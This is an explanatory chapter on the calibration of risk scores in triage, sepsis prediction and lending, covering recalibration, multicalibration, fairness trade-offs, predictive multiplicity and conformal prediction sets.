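A nurse who uses a 2% risk threshold to choose between waiting and urgent care needs scores near 2% to be accurate. The choice is the same whether the highest-scoring patients have a true risk of 20% or 40%, because both are far above the threshold. Calibration near the threshold is therefore worth checking separately, using patients whose scores fall close to it. This takes many patients, because even among 1,000 with scores of about 2%, chance alone could produce an observed frequency anywhere from about 1.1% to 2.9%.

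Net benefit combines the threshold with what happens to the patients above it. It counts the cases the score catches and subtracts the false alarms, after weighting each false alarm by its cost relative to a miss:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. The weight t/(1 − t) follows from the threshold formula, and at a threshold of 2% it is 0.02/0.98, or 1/49. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients in units of cases caught. It compares the original score with a recalibrated one that assigns the three bands their observed frequencies of 1%, 6% and 20%.

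| Threshold | Act on everyone | Act on no one | Original score | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1 | 0 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 8% | −57.6 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 30% | −390 | 0 | −7.1 | 0 |

At a 2% threshold, the original score flags 200 patients, of whom 19 have the condition, so its net benefit is 19 − 181/49 = 15.3. This is more than twice the net benefit of seeing everyone urgently, which is what a policy based only on the base rate of 2.7% would do. Recalibration changes no decisions at this threshold, so it adds no net benefit.

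At a threshold of 30%, which might apply to an invasive procedure, acting on the original score is worse than doing nothing. Fifty patients get the procedure because their score is 40%, and forty of them don't need it. After recalibration nobody is above the threshold, so the harm disappears. The same miscalibrated score is useful for one decision and harmful for another, though the AUC is 0.78 throughout.

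Van Calster and colleagues recommend decision curve analysis, which plots net benefit over the range of thresholds that clinicians would consider reasonable. They argue that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to justify using a model, because neither accounts for the consequences of errors. Net benefit does, but it still assumes that staff act on the score and that the threshold weighs those consequences correctly.

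### Repairing the scale

Recalibration adjusts a score's scale without retraining the model. The simplest method shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount until the average score matches the overall rate, as the researchers did with the Kenyan triage score. For our thousand visits, the shift turns 1%, 10% and 40% into about 0.6%, 5.9% and 27%. The middle band is now close, but the top is still too high and the bottom has become too low.

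Platt scaling, which takes its name from the computer scientist John Platt, fits the slope as well as the shift. It uses the regression line above as a correction, so that

new log-odds = −1.07 + 0.77 × old log-odds

A score of 40% has log-odds of −0.41, which becomes −1.38, or 20%. The other two bands come out at 1% and 6%. The fit is this good because I chose three bands whose errors lie almost on a straight line.

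Real scores can be off in ways that no straight line corrects.

Isotonic regression makes a weaker assumption, that a higher score should never mean a lower risk. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls as the score rises. If 100 patients at 3% had four events and 100 patients at 5% had two, it pools them and gives all 200 a risk of 6/200, or 3%. It can correct errors of almost any shape, but it needs more cases than Platt scaling, which estimates only two numbers. With few cases it also produces false certainty. If none of the 200 lowest-scoring patients had an event, isotonic regression would give a new patient with a score in that range a risk of exactly 0%.

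Analysts should fit either correction on cases that the model was not trained on, and check it on a further set. In our example, the new 20% for the top band is based on ten events, so it could still be far from the true rate. Recalibration adds no information about patients. It removes the reliability error from the Brier score but at best leaves the resolution unchanged. If a lender's score is the same for two applicants, recalibrating it will not separate them.

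### A sepsis score in different hospitals

Whether a score is calibrated depends on where it is used. The best-documented example in hospitals is the Epic Sepsis Model, an early-warning tool from Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can lead to septic shock, and every hour of delay in treating it matters. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

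In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the original version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The AUC was 0.63, and calibration was poor. At a score of 6 or more, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

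Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. So the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised, which is a form of the selective labels problem. Singh objected to Epic's definition of the outcome, not its analysis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

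Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses many small decision trees instead of a regression equation, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems, each of which had retrained it on its own patients. It ranked patients better than the original at every site. The table shows the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and how many of the patients who reached that score had sepsis.

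| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Patients at or above that score who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If the scores were probabilities, at least 37% of the flagged patients at Emory should have had sepsis, because each had reached a score of 37. Only 25% did, and the other three systems also fell short of the minimum implied by their alert scores. Part of the shortfall may come from repeated scoring, since a patient who is scored hundreds of times has many chances to reach the alert score on one unusual reading. The variation between hospitals is harder to explain away, and a hospital that copied Michigan's alert score of 14 would get a very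 different mixture of alerts and misses from Michigan's.

A score of 60 from Epic's sepsis model does not mean a 60% risk, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) state in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Users might easily think it does, because Epic described the original score as "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis" (quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*).

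Dutta and colleagues trained the second version on local data, then ran it silently on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. They compared one set of scores with three official definitions of sepsis, which 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2% of patients met. No single set of scores can be calibrated to all three, because the rates differ more than twofold. On the strictest definition, Medicare's quality measure, the model had its best discrimination (AUC 0.94) but its worst calibration (ECE 0.07).

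The model's ECE was 0.05 on the sepsis definition it was trained on. Only 2.9% of patients had sepsis by that definition, so a program that gave everyone a score of zero would have had a lower ECE, 0.029. Dutta and colleagues called the calibration relatively poor and found a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms are given little weight.

The period a probability covers matters as much as the definition of the outcome. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local training at three hospitals around Boston. Of the patients who reached a score of 25, 14.5% had sepsis. When they instead measured how often an alert at a given hour was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours, the figure was 4%, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. A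 clinician responding to an alert needs the eight-hour figure, but most published validations report something closer to the patient-level one.

A model can lose calibration when it is used where a condition is more or less common, even if everything else stays the same. Suppose a model is trained on patients of whom 7.1% have sepsis, then used at a hospital where 2.2% do. If the warning signs are equally informative in both places, each patient's true odds of sepsis at the new hospital are about 0.29 times what the model predicts. A patient given a 20% risk by the model then has a true risk of about 7%. The ranking of patients is unchanged, so the AUC does not reveal the error, but shifting everyone's log-odds by the same amount corrects it completely.

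Moving a model to a new hospital can make its probabilities less accurate, because hospitals differ in how quickly they run blood tests and in how doctors prescribe antibiotics, and this changes what the same entry in a record implies about a patient. A model can also underestimate risk after a move. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* tested a Dutch model for general practice on patients at a teaching hospital, where 37% had sepsis. The fuller version of the model had an AUC of 0.84, but sepsis was 1.5 times as common as it predicted. A simplified version had an AUC of 0.80, and sepsis was 1.4 times as common as it predicted.

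### Loans that default together

Calibration can also fail in one place as time passes, and lending is especially exposed to this because borrowers share an economy. If 10,000 borrowers each had an independent 10% risk of default, the share who defaulted would almost always fall between 9.4% and 10.6%. But a recession raises the risk for nearly all of them at once. The variance of the default rate in a group of n loans made in the same year is

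average of π(1 − π)/n + variance of π

where π is now the default rate that the year's conditions would produce. Adding loans shrinks the first term and leaves the second alone. Ten thousand loans from one year are a great deal of evidence about borrowers and a single piece of evidence about the economy.

If default rates for one kind of borrower alternate between 6% in good years and 14% in bad ones, a score of 10% is calibrated over the whole cycle but wrong by four percentage points every year.

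Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess personal loan applicants, publishes an estimate of how large these swings are. Its Upstart Macro Index divides the default rate that current conditions produce by the long-run average for the same kind of borrower, so a value of 1.25 means defaults are 25% above average. In Upstart's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Paul Gu, then its chief technology officer, put the index at about 0.8 on average in 2021 and in the 1.4s for most of 2025. Statistically identical loans were thus 43% less likely to default in 2021 than in most of 2025. According to the index's activity log, which Upstart (2026) updates monthly, the index has been above 1.0 since early 2022, peaked at 1.68 in 2024 and stood at 1.53 on 3 November 2026.

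For a borrower whose long-run risk of default is 10%, those figures mean a risk of about 8% in 2021, 16.8% at the peak and 15.3% in November 2026. Suppose a lender gains $600 on a personal loan that is repaid and loses $4,400 on one that defaults. It breaks even at a default risk of 12%, so the loan is worth making at the long-run 10%. Although the borrowers' scores would be the same in both periods, a hundred such loans would have earned the lender about $20,000 in the conditions of 2021 and would lose it about $16,500 in those of late 2026.

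Upstart responds by recalibrating its models to current economic conditions. The models include the calendar date alongside thousands of facts about borrowers and loans, and the company attributes any default risk associated with the date to the economy. When the index rises, new applicants get higher predicted losses, so they pay more interest and fewer of them are approved. But Upstart (2026) acknowledges that it cannot accurately forecast the economy. Later changes in the economy still affect loans made when the index is low. Borrowers were still repaying many of their 2021 loans when the default risk from the economy had about doubled.

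The index deserves some caution, because Upstart has a commercial interest in it and calculates it from its own loans with its own models. It also suits a lender better to attribute a change to the economy than to a worse model. If Upstart's applicants became riskier in ways that its variables miss, the estimated effect of the date would include that, and the index would rise without any change in the economy. Upstart reports that the index moves with savings rates, inflation and interest rates, which suggests that much of it reflects the economy. It is less clear whether 1.0 is still the long-run average, because the index has been above it for more than four years. Upstart warns that the figures come only from personal loans and may not apply to other borrowers, so they are not a reliable guide to mortgages.

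A lender could instead keep the long-run score and hold enough capital to survive the bad years. Approvals would then be steadier, and a borrower's chances would depend less on the month they applied. But the score would no longer be the probability that a loan made today will default, so comparing it with a threshold based on today's costs would often lead to the wrong choice.

### What monitoring can detect

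A hospital that predicts heart attacks within 30 days can compare scores with outcomes after a month, although it may need many months to collect enough events near the threshold. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC and a related measure of ranking every week and found no drift in either. Measures of ranking can stay the same when calibration drifts, so a hospital also has to compare the scores themselves with observed frequencies.

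A lender that predicts defaults within two years has to wait two years to make the same comparison, and it keeps lending with the same score in the meantime. Some warning signs in the applications are visible at once, such as a rise in average debt or a new employer-verification service that leaves fields blank. These signs show that the score is being used on different people, but not whether its predictions for them are wrong.

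Late payments give an early warning of defaults. Upstart models the chance that a borrower moves each month from paying on time to being one payment behind, then two, and so on to default. Upstart says defaults come three to five months after the first missed payment, so a rise in missed payments raises its estimates before the defaults arrive. A lender without such a model can compare loans of the same age. Suppose that 4% of earlier loans were 60 days late within six months, and 10% eventually defaulted. If 6% of this year's loans are 60 days late at the same age, the lender might expect about 15% to default. With 10,000 loans, that is 600 late borrowers instead of the expected 400, far more than chance would produce if borrowers fell behind independently. With 500 loans, it is 30 instead of 20, which is suggestive at best.

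The projection from 6% to 15% assumes that late borrowers go on to default as often as they used to. That assumption is weakest when conditions change quickly. A lender that lets struggling borrowers pause payments will record fewer of them as late, and a wave of layoffs can push people from late to default faster than before. Early payments also do little to predict which mortgages will fail in their fifth year, following a divorce or a fall in house prices.

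Monitoring cannot show how refused applicants would have repaid, and it cannot detect a recession that has not begun. Before a recession, a lender can recalculate its decisions using the default rates of past bad years. If a group of loans has a 10% default risk at the long-run average and is worth making only below 12%, a 20% rise in defaults makes the loans unprofitable. Upstart's index has been well above that level since 2025.

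## Calibration for groups and for individuals

Cases that share a score can differ in ways that a lender or hospital could have noticed. Suppose a lender estimates a 6% risk of default for each of 1,000 applicants, and 60 would default, so the score is calibrated. Two hundred of the applicants are self-employed, and only four of those (2%) would default, compared with 56 of the other 800 (7%). If the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 5%, it refuses all 1,000, including the self-employed applicants, whose loans would have earned it an expected $1,800 each.

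### Right overall and wrong for a group

The Framingham score, which estimates a person's risk of heart disease, was developed in a predominantly white population. *Against reflexive recalibration* notes that researchers found it overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and underestimated it for a group of Indigenous Australians. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* tested Singapore's version in two local cohorts. Calibration was generally satisfactory, but in one cohort the score overestimated risk for Chinese and Indian men.

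An overall average easily hides such errors. In a cohort of 1.1 million women, the Framingham score predicted only 3% more cardiovascular disease than occurred. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* uses that cohort to explain why researchers should also check calibration by age group.

Emergency departments have the same problem. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which patients two Boston hospitals would admit, using 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess and 22,222 to Boston Children's. They calculated the ECE separately for each combination of race and gender. It averaged 0.083 at Beth Israel Deaconess and 0.111 at Boston Children's, so the typical score was off by eight to eleven percentage points.

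Part of that is noise, because some of these groups were very small. Beth Israel Deaconess recorded 427 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients in nine years, and Boston Children's recorded 28 in its three months of data. With half the visits set aside for testing, the children's hospital had only about 14 such visits to test the model on.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. The analyst lists the groups that matter, which may overlap and may combine several features, such as self-employed applicants under 30 who rent. A score is multicalibrated if, for every group S on the list and every score value s,

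P(Y = 1 | score = s, member of S) is within α of s

where α is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. (The full definition excuses a small fraction of each group, because some score values are too rare to check.)

A simple algorithm achieves this by repeatedly searching the list for a group whose members at some score have a different observed frequency, and moving their scores to that frequency. In the example above, it would find that the 200 self-employed applicants scored at 6% default at 2%, and change their score to 2%, so the lender can approve them. The 800 people still at 6% now have an observed frequency of 7%, which the self-employed applicants' lower rate had hidden in the average. The algorithm moves them to 7%, finds no other errors and stops.

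The search always ends, because every correction brings the scores closer to the true risks. The distance can be measured by adding up the squared gap between score and true risk over all 1,000 applicants. If everyone within each group has the same risk, this total starts at 200 × 0.04² + 800 × 0.01² = 0.40. The first correction lowers it by 0.32 and the second by 0.08. In general, correcting a group of n people by an amount d lowers the total by n × d². The total cannot fall below zero, so the number of corrections of a given size is limited.

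The same argument shows that multicalibration reduces accuracy very little, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can correct any existing model in this way while increasing its squared error at most slightly, and that large corrections reduce the error. Lett and colleagues found the same in practice. At Beth Israel Deaconess, correcting for every combination of race and gender cut the average error from 0.083 to 0.065, and the AUC stayed at 0.85. Correcting for race and gender separately cut the error only to 0.074, because a score can be right for women and right for Asian patients and still be wrong for Asian women.

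The main difficulty with multicalibration is the amount of data it needs, which depends much more on the permitted error than on the number of groups. The number of records required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although computing time grows in proportion to it. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of cases must grow with the cube of 1/error, compared with the square for ordinary calibration, so halving the error takes about eight times as many cases instead of four. The guarantee for the 2017 algorithm, converted to the same measure, implied 128 times as many cases for the same halving. If the list of groups is fixed, the number of cases grows only with the square, because the analyst can estimate a frequency for each combination of groups. But ten overlapping yes-or-no groups can produce 1,024 combinations, each of which needs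 its own cases.

These growth rates are worst cases, so a hospital needs a separate, rough calculation to estimate how many records to collect. To confirm that patients scored at 2% have a true risk within half a point of that, it needs about 3,000 of them. To check this for a group that makes up 1% of patients, it needs about 300,000 patients with scores near 2%. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes one study on that scale, in which Barda and colleagues recalibrated a heart-risk score and a fracture score, each on more than a million patients, and set a minimum group size of 5,000. Lett and colleagues allowed corrections for groups as small as 0.1% of the sample, or about 80 visits in half of the larger dataset. With 80 visits and a true risk of 10%, chance alone can move the observed frequency by about seven points, far more than the one-point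 tolerance they set. Some of their corrections must have fitted noise, though errors on new patients still fell.

*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that a model with low prediction error is often already close to calibrated within groups, so it may need little correction. Correction can also do harm if the records are wrong. *Against reflexive recalibration* warns against adjusting a score without asking why it was off. If members of one group tend to go to another hospital for heart attacks, their recorded rate will be too low, and recalibrating to those records will lower their scores.

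### Two calibrated groups, one of them refused

Suppose two groups of 300 applicants each have a 10% default rate. The first group has full credit files, so a lender can score 200 people at 2% and 100 at 26%. The second group has thin files, with so little information that everyone is scored at 10%. Both sets of scores are calibrated because people default at the predicted rates: 4 of the 200 and 26 of the 100 in the first group, and 30 of the 300 in the second.

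At a 5% threshold, the lender approves two-thirds of the first group and nobody in the second. Of the 270 people in each group who would have repaid, it refuses 74 in the first and all 270 in the second, even though the two groups have the same average risk and the lender based every decision on an accurate score.

Multicalibration helps only if the lender has information that the model ignored. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a lender could hide the creditworthy members of a group by giving everyone in it the group's average score. Their method catches this if the lender's records distinguish those members from the rest. They acknowledge that their guarantee means little when the files contain too little information to do so. Blattner and Nelson's work on credit files suggests that this is common.

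A lender could treat the two groups equally by throwing away the first group's files and scoring everyone at 10%, but then nobody would get a loan. Only finding out more about the second group, for instance from rent payments, would help anyone in it.

Thin files don't always hurt people. With a threshold of 12%, as for the personal loans described earlier, the lender would approve everyone in the second group and refuse a third of the first. In triage, where thresholds are low, patients with little on record may all get urgent care because their average risk is above 2%. Missing information moves risk estimates toward the average, which hurts people who need an estimate different from the average to get a loan or urgent care.

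### When base rates differ

The next example gives both groups equally informative scores, but more people in group B would default. The threshold is again 5%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 100 | 160 |
| Scored 4% and approved | 750, of whom 30 default | 500, of whom 20 default |
| Scored 28% and refused | 250, of whom 70 would default | 500, of whom 140 would default |
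| Good payers refused | 180 of 900 (20%) | 360 of 840 (43%) |
| Defaulters approved | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 of 160 (12.5%) |

The score is calibrated in both groups, yet a good payer in group B is more than twice as likely to be refused. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that no cleverer score would avoid this kind of difference. Let b be a group's default rate, x the average score of its members who repay, and y the average score of its members who default. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals b:

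(1 − b)x + by = b, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = b/(1 − b)

If good payers have the same average score in both groups, and defaulters do too, the left side is the same for both groups. The right side must then also be the same, so the groups have the same default rate. The one exception is perfect prediction, where the average score is x = 0 for good payers and y = 1 for defaulters.

Alexandra Chouldechova proved a related result for yes-or-no decisions, which *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) derives from a more general theorem. If approved applicants default equally often in both groups, and refused applicants would default equally often in both groups, then the error rates in the last two rows cannot both match across groups unless the groups' overall default rates match. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) found that calibration also conflicts with the weaker requirement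 that only a weighted sum of the two error rates match.

The lender could force a match by approving 267 of the 500 group B applicants with a 28% risk of default, chosen at random, so that it refused only 20% of the group's good payers. It would lose an expected $13,800 on each of these loans, and about 75 more households would default. The share of group B's defaulters who get loans would rise from 12.5% to 59%, moving it further from group A's 30%.

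One reply is that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a year-ahead forecast for ten winter days that gives an 80% chance of rain each day in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecast was as good as it could be, but on the days that turned out sunny it had given the first city a much higher chance of rain. Nobody could have picked out those days in advance, just as the lender could not have told the refused good payers from the defaulters with the same score. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) defends a similar view on philosophical grounds, that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure.

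*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* instead requires the scores to be calibrated and the decisions based on them to have equal error rates. The theorem does not rule out having both, because scores and decisions are separate outputs. This works in some cases, but in the table it conflicts with the lender's threshold. If group B had group A's error rates, the lender would approve 720 of B's members and 48 of them (6.7%) would default, but lending pays only up to a default rate of 5%.

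Others question the base rates. At Beth Israel Deaconess, 14% of visits by Black patients ended in admission, compared with 39% of visits by white patients. Some of that gap may reflect age and illness, and some may reflect whom doctors choose to admit. A model calibrated to admissions in each group would reproduce both parts of the gap. In lending, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that an accurate score passes on the effect of any past discrimination that lowered a group's salaries, and that preferential treatment may then be justified. Calibration can show that the score matches the records, but the lender still has to decide whether to act on those records in the same way for everyone.

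### Which group does a patient belong to?

Everything so far concerns groups, but the nurse has to assess one patient. Suppose a 58-year-old woman with diabetes has chest pain. In the hospital's records, 3% of women under 60 with chest pain had a heart attack, as did 9% of patients with diabetes. Forty earlier patients shared her age band, sex, diabetes and symptoms, and two of them (5%) had heart attacks. All three figures are correct, and philosophers call the problem of choosing which one to apply to her the reference-class problem.

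The narrowest group that matches a person may be too small to give a precise estimate of their risk. If two of the forty people in a group have the outcome, the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Adding more features shrinks the group further, until the person is its only member. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) argues that the difficulty is not only practical, because valid methods that use different risk factors can give the same person very different risks, and there is no unique way to distribute a population's risk among its members.

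*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this is not really a problem, because different methods are calibrated on different sets of people and a user can choose one that is calibrated on the sets that matter to them. This is sensible advice for a hospital choosing software, but it doesn't solve the problem for an individual patient, because two methods can both be calibrated on the hospital's chosen sets and still give her different scores. For example, one method could give everyone a score of 10%, while the other gives some patients 2% and the rest 26%.

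Data can settle some disagreements between models. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) notes that we can't measure one person's probability, but we can measure the average outcome in a large group and reject a model whose average prediction for that group is different. If one model gives each of 2,000 loan applicants a 4% chance of default, another gives them 8%, and 160 of them (8%) default, the first model is wrong. If the models disagree about only thirty people, we may never be able to tell from the records which is better.

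### Equally accurate models that disagree

Developers can usually choose among many models that fit the same records about equally well. When these models give the same person conflicting predictions, this is called predictive multiplicity.

Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, showed this with 6,087 patients who might have had a blood clot in a deep leg vein. They trained five kinds of model on the same six facts about each patient, such as age and the result of a blood test. The three models with an AUC of 0.84 gave one patient risks of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, on either side of the 2% threshold at which doctors would investigate further. Two models with slightly lower AUCs gave the same patient 0% and 10%. Another patient got 36%, 37% and, from the weakest model, 3%, all above 2%, so the decision would have been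 the same.

The three models differed more in quality than their AUCs suggest. The one that gave 2.8% put all 6,087 patients at or above 2%, so it could not have ruled out a clot in anyone. The neural network, which gave 1.2%, underestimated the risk for patients it put below the threshold. About 5% of them had a clot, although Yusufujiang and colleagues describe its calibration as good. Checking calibration near 2% would have disqualified both models for this decision and so removed the disagreement about that patient.

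Careful checking doesn't remove all of the instability in individual scores. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each of several models 100 times and recorded how much a given person's score varied. They used simulated patients, whose true risks they knew. The table shows the width of the range that contained 95% of the scores for people with a true risk between 40% and 50%.

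| Model | 500 training cases, new sample each time | 5,000 training cases, new sample each time | Same 500 cases, new random starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26 points | 8 points | 0 points |
| Large neural network | 49 points | 15 points | 14 points |

On average, all the models classified between 72% and 74% of patients correctly, so accuracy alone would give a developer little reason to prefer one. Yet with 500 cases, the neural network could give the same patient a probability of 20% or almost 70%, depending on which patients it had learned from. The last column shows the variation caused only by the random numbers from which a neural network's training starts. Miller and Blume call this effect comparable in size to that of drawing new training data, but in their figures for 500 cases it is 14 points, a little over a quarter as large.

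Retraining a model changes its decisions less than its scores. In the simulation, recommendations changed from one training run to the next almost only for patients near the threshold. Miller and Blume then used records from a trial of heart attack treatment, in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The neural networks' scores varied most for high-risk patients, far above the threshold of about 7%, so many of the changes would not have affected treatment. A wrong choice also does little harm near the threshold, provided that the patient's true risk is near it too. But an unstable model can give a score near the threshold to a patient whose true risk is far from it.

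Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that many similarly accurate models of reoffending agreed about individual inmates much more often than in the theoretical worst case. When the models disagree, Singh and Castillo suggest giving the inmate the lowest risk any model assigns. This favours the person the score might harm, but the lowest of several estimates tends to be too low, so the result would need recalibrating. In triage, the same rule would send home the patient with scores of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, so a cautious hospital would use the highest score instead.

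There is less published evidence on lending. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites a study of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every applicant, although gender influenced one and income and tax history influenced the other. The lender would have refused the same applicants with either model, but for different reasons.

Researchers disagree about what it means for a person when models make conflicting predictions about them. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) says that good models that contradict each other about someone arguably cannot make a reliable prediction for that person, however accurate they are on average. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) calls the outcome arbitrary when it depends on a random starting number. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) rejects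 the word "arbitrary" for a model that serves the decision-maker's purpose as well as any other, but says it may be unfair for one model to decide the same way about the same people everywhere.

That last worry applies to mortgages. If every lender used the same model and it happened to put an applicant's risk of default at 6% instead of 4%, they would all refuse her, whereas with several models the second or third lender might approve her.

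### What "your risk is 10%" says about you

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that her risk of a heart attack is 10%. Whether or not she has one, we can't judge the figure from her outcome alone, because a single case can refute only an estimate of 0% or 100%.

The reference-class problem is another argument that these probabilities have no meaning for an individual. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Philip Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next year. An insurer can look up the death rate among people who share Sam's age, habits and medical history. Dawid accepts that this rate is the right figure to use for Sam if the insurer has no reason to distinguish him from those people. But he calls it an "individualized risk" rather than an "individual risk", because it changes with the list of characteristics and Sam has many that are not on the list.

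Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead start by assuming that every person has a true probability of the outcome, and they judge scores by their distance from it. But they define it as the probability given all the information available to the algorithm, so it would also change if the records did. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that nearly every interpretation of probability faces some version of the reference-class problem. Giving up group frequencies therefore doesn't produce a probability that depends only on the individual.

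The 10% describes each of the hundred look-alike patients if their risks are equal, but none of them if ten were certain from the start to be cases and the rest were certain not to be. The nurse should do the same thing either way, because the threshold formula depends only on the average risk of patients she cannot tell apart. For her decision, the 10% is the best estimate from what she knows, and it applies to this patient as much as to any of the others.

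A patient or applicant often wants to know whether their risk estimate would hold up under closer examination. If a loan applicant has a full credit file and several models agree on a 10% risk of default, the estimate probably would hold up, unless the lender used a new kind of evidence. If the applicant has a thin file, the 10% mostly reflects how little the lender knows, and her estimate might change to 2% or 26% if she brought in her bank statements.

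## Prediction sets, ranges and abstention

A risk score of 10% does not show how much evidence supports it. A developer can indicate this by giving a range around the risk or a list of possible answers instead of one. The model can also abstain, which means it gives no prediction and passes the case to a person or prompts for more information.

### A range around a risk

Suppose 200 earlier patients had the same record on arrival as a new patient, and 20 of them had heart attacks. The best estimate of the risk is 10%, but 200 patients are too few to determine the rate exactly, and the usual 95% range is 6% to 15%. The lower end is the risk at which 20 or more of 200 patients would have heart attacks only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the risk at which 20 or fewer would have them only 2.5% of the time. If many hospitals calculated a range this way from their own samples, at least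 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

An analyst can retrain a model with many features on many random resamples of the records, score a new patient with each retrained model, and use the middle 95% of those scores as the range. The range reflects the kind of instability that Miller and Blume measured, but not errors that all the retrained models share, such as those caused by selective labels.

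The range of 6% to 15% is for the patient's risk, but people easily mistake it for a range for the outcome. The patient will either have a heart attack or not, so the outcome is 0% or 100%, and both are outside the range. With 20,000 earlier patients and 2,000 heart attacks, the range narrows to between 9.6% and 10.4%, but this patient's outcome is as hard to predict as before.

A range of 6 to 15% is entirely above a 2% threshold, so the nurse would make the same choice anywhere within it. A range of 1 to 6% crosses the threshold, so a larger sample could change the decision for everyone with that record. If the nurse has to decide at once, she should still use the best estimate, because the expected loss depends only on the average risk.

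### Building a prediction set for triage levels

A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a stated rate. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which works with any model that gives a probability to each answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, which has four steps when applied to the five ESI levels with a 90% target.

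1. Take 99 past patients whose true levels are on record and who were not in the model's training data.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave the true level. If a patient belonged at level 3 and the model gave level 3 a probability of 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every level that would score 0.85 or less, which means every level with a probability of at least 15%.

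The table shows the result for four invented patients.

| Complaint | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprained ankle | 0% | 1% | 6% | 90% | 3% | 4 |
| Abdominal pain | 1% | 16% | 78% | 4% | 1% | 2, 3 |
| Chest pain | 3% | 75% | 18% | 3% | 1% | 2, 3 |
| Dizziness | 3% | 22% | 40% | 20% | 15% | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the 99 past patients and the new one could equally well have come in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the hundred, from smallest to largest. The set leaves out the true level only if the new score is among the ten largest, and the chance of that is 10 in 100. So the set contains the true level 90% of the time. (Taking the 89th smallest score, which is closer to 90% of 99, would give only 89%.)

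This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, because a bad model gets a higher cut-off and longer lists. But it does require exchangeability, which fails if the 99 patients came in summer and the new one arrives during a flu epidemic, or if another hospital uses the same cut-off. Hullman and colleagues mention versions of the method that reweight the past cases or adjust the cut-off as errors come in, though a hospital can only adjust for errors it learns of.

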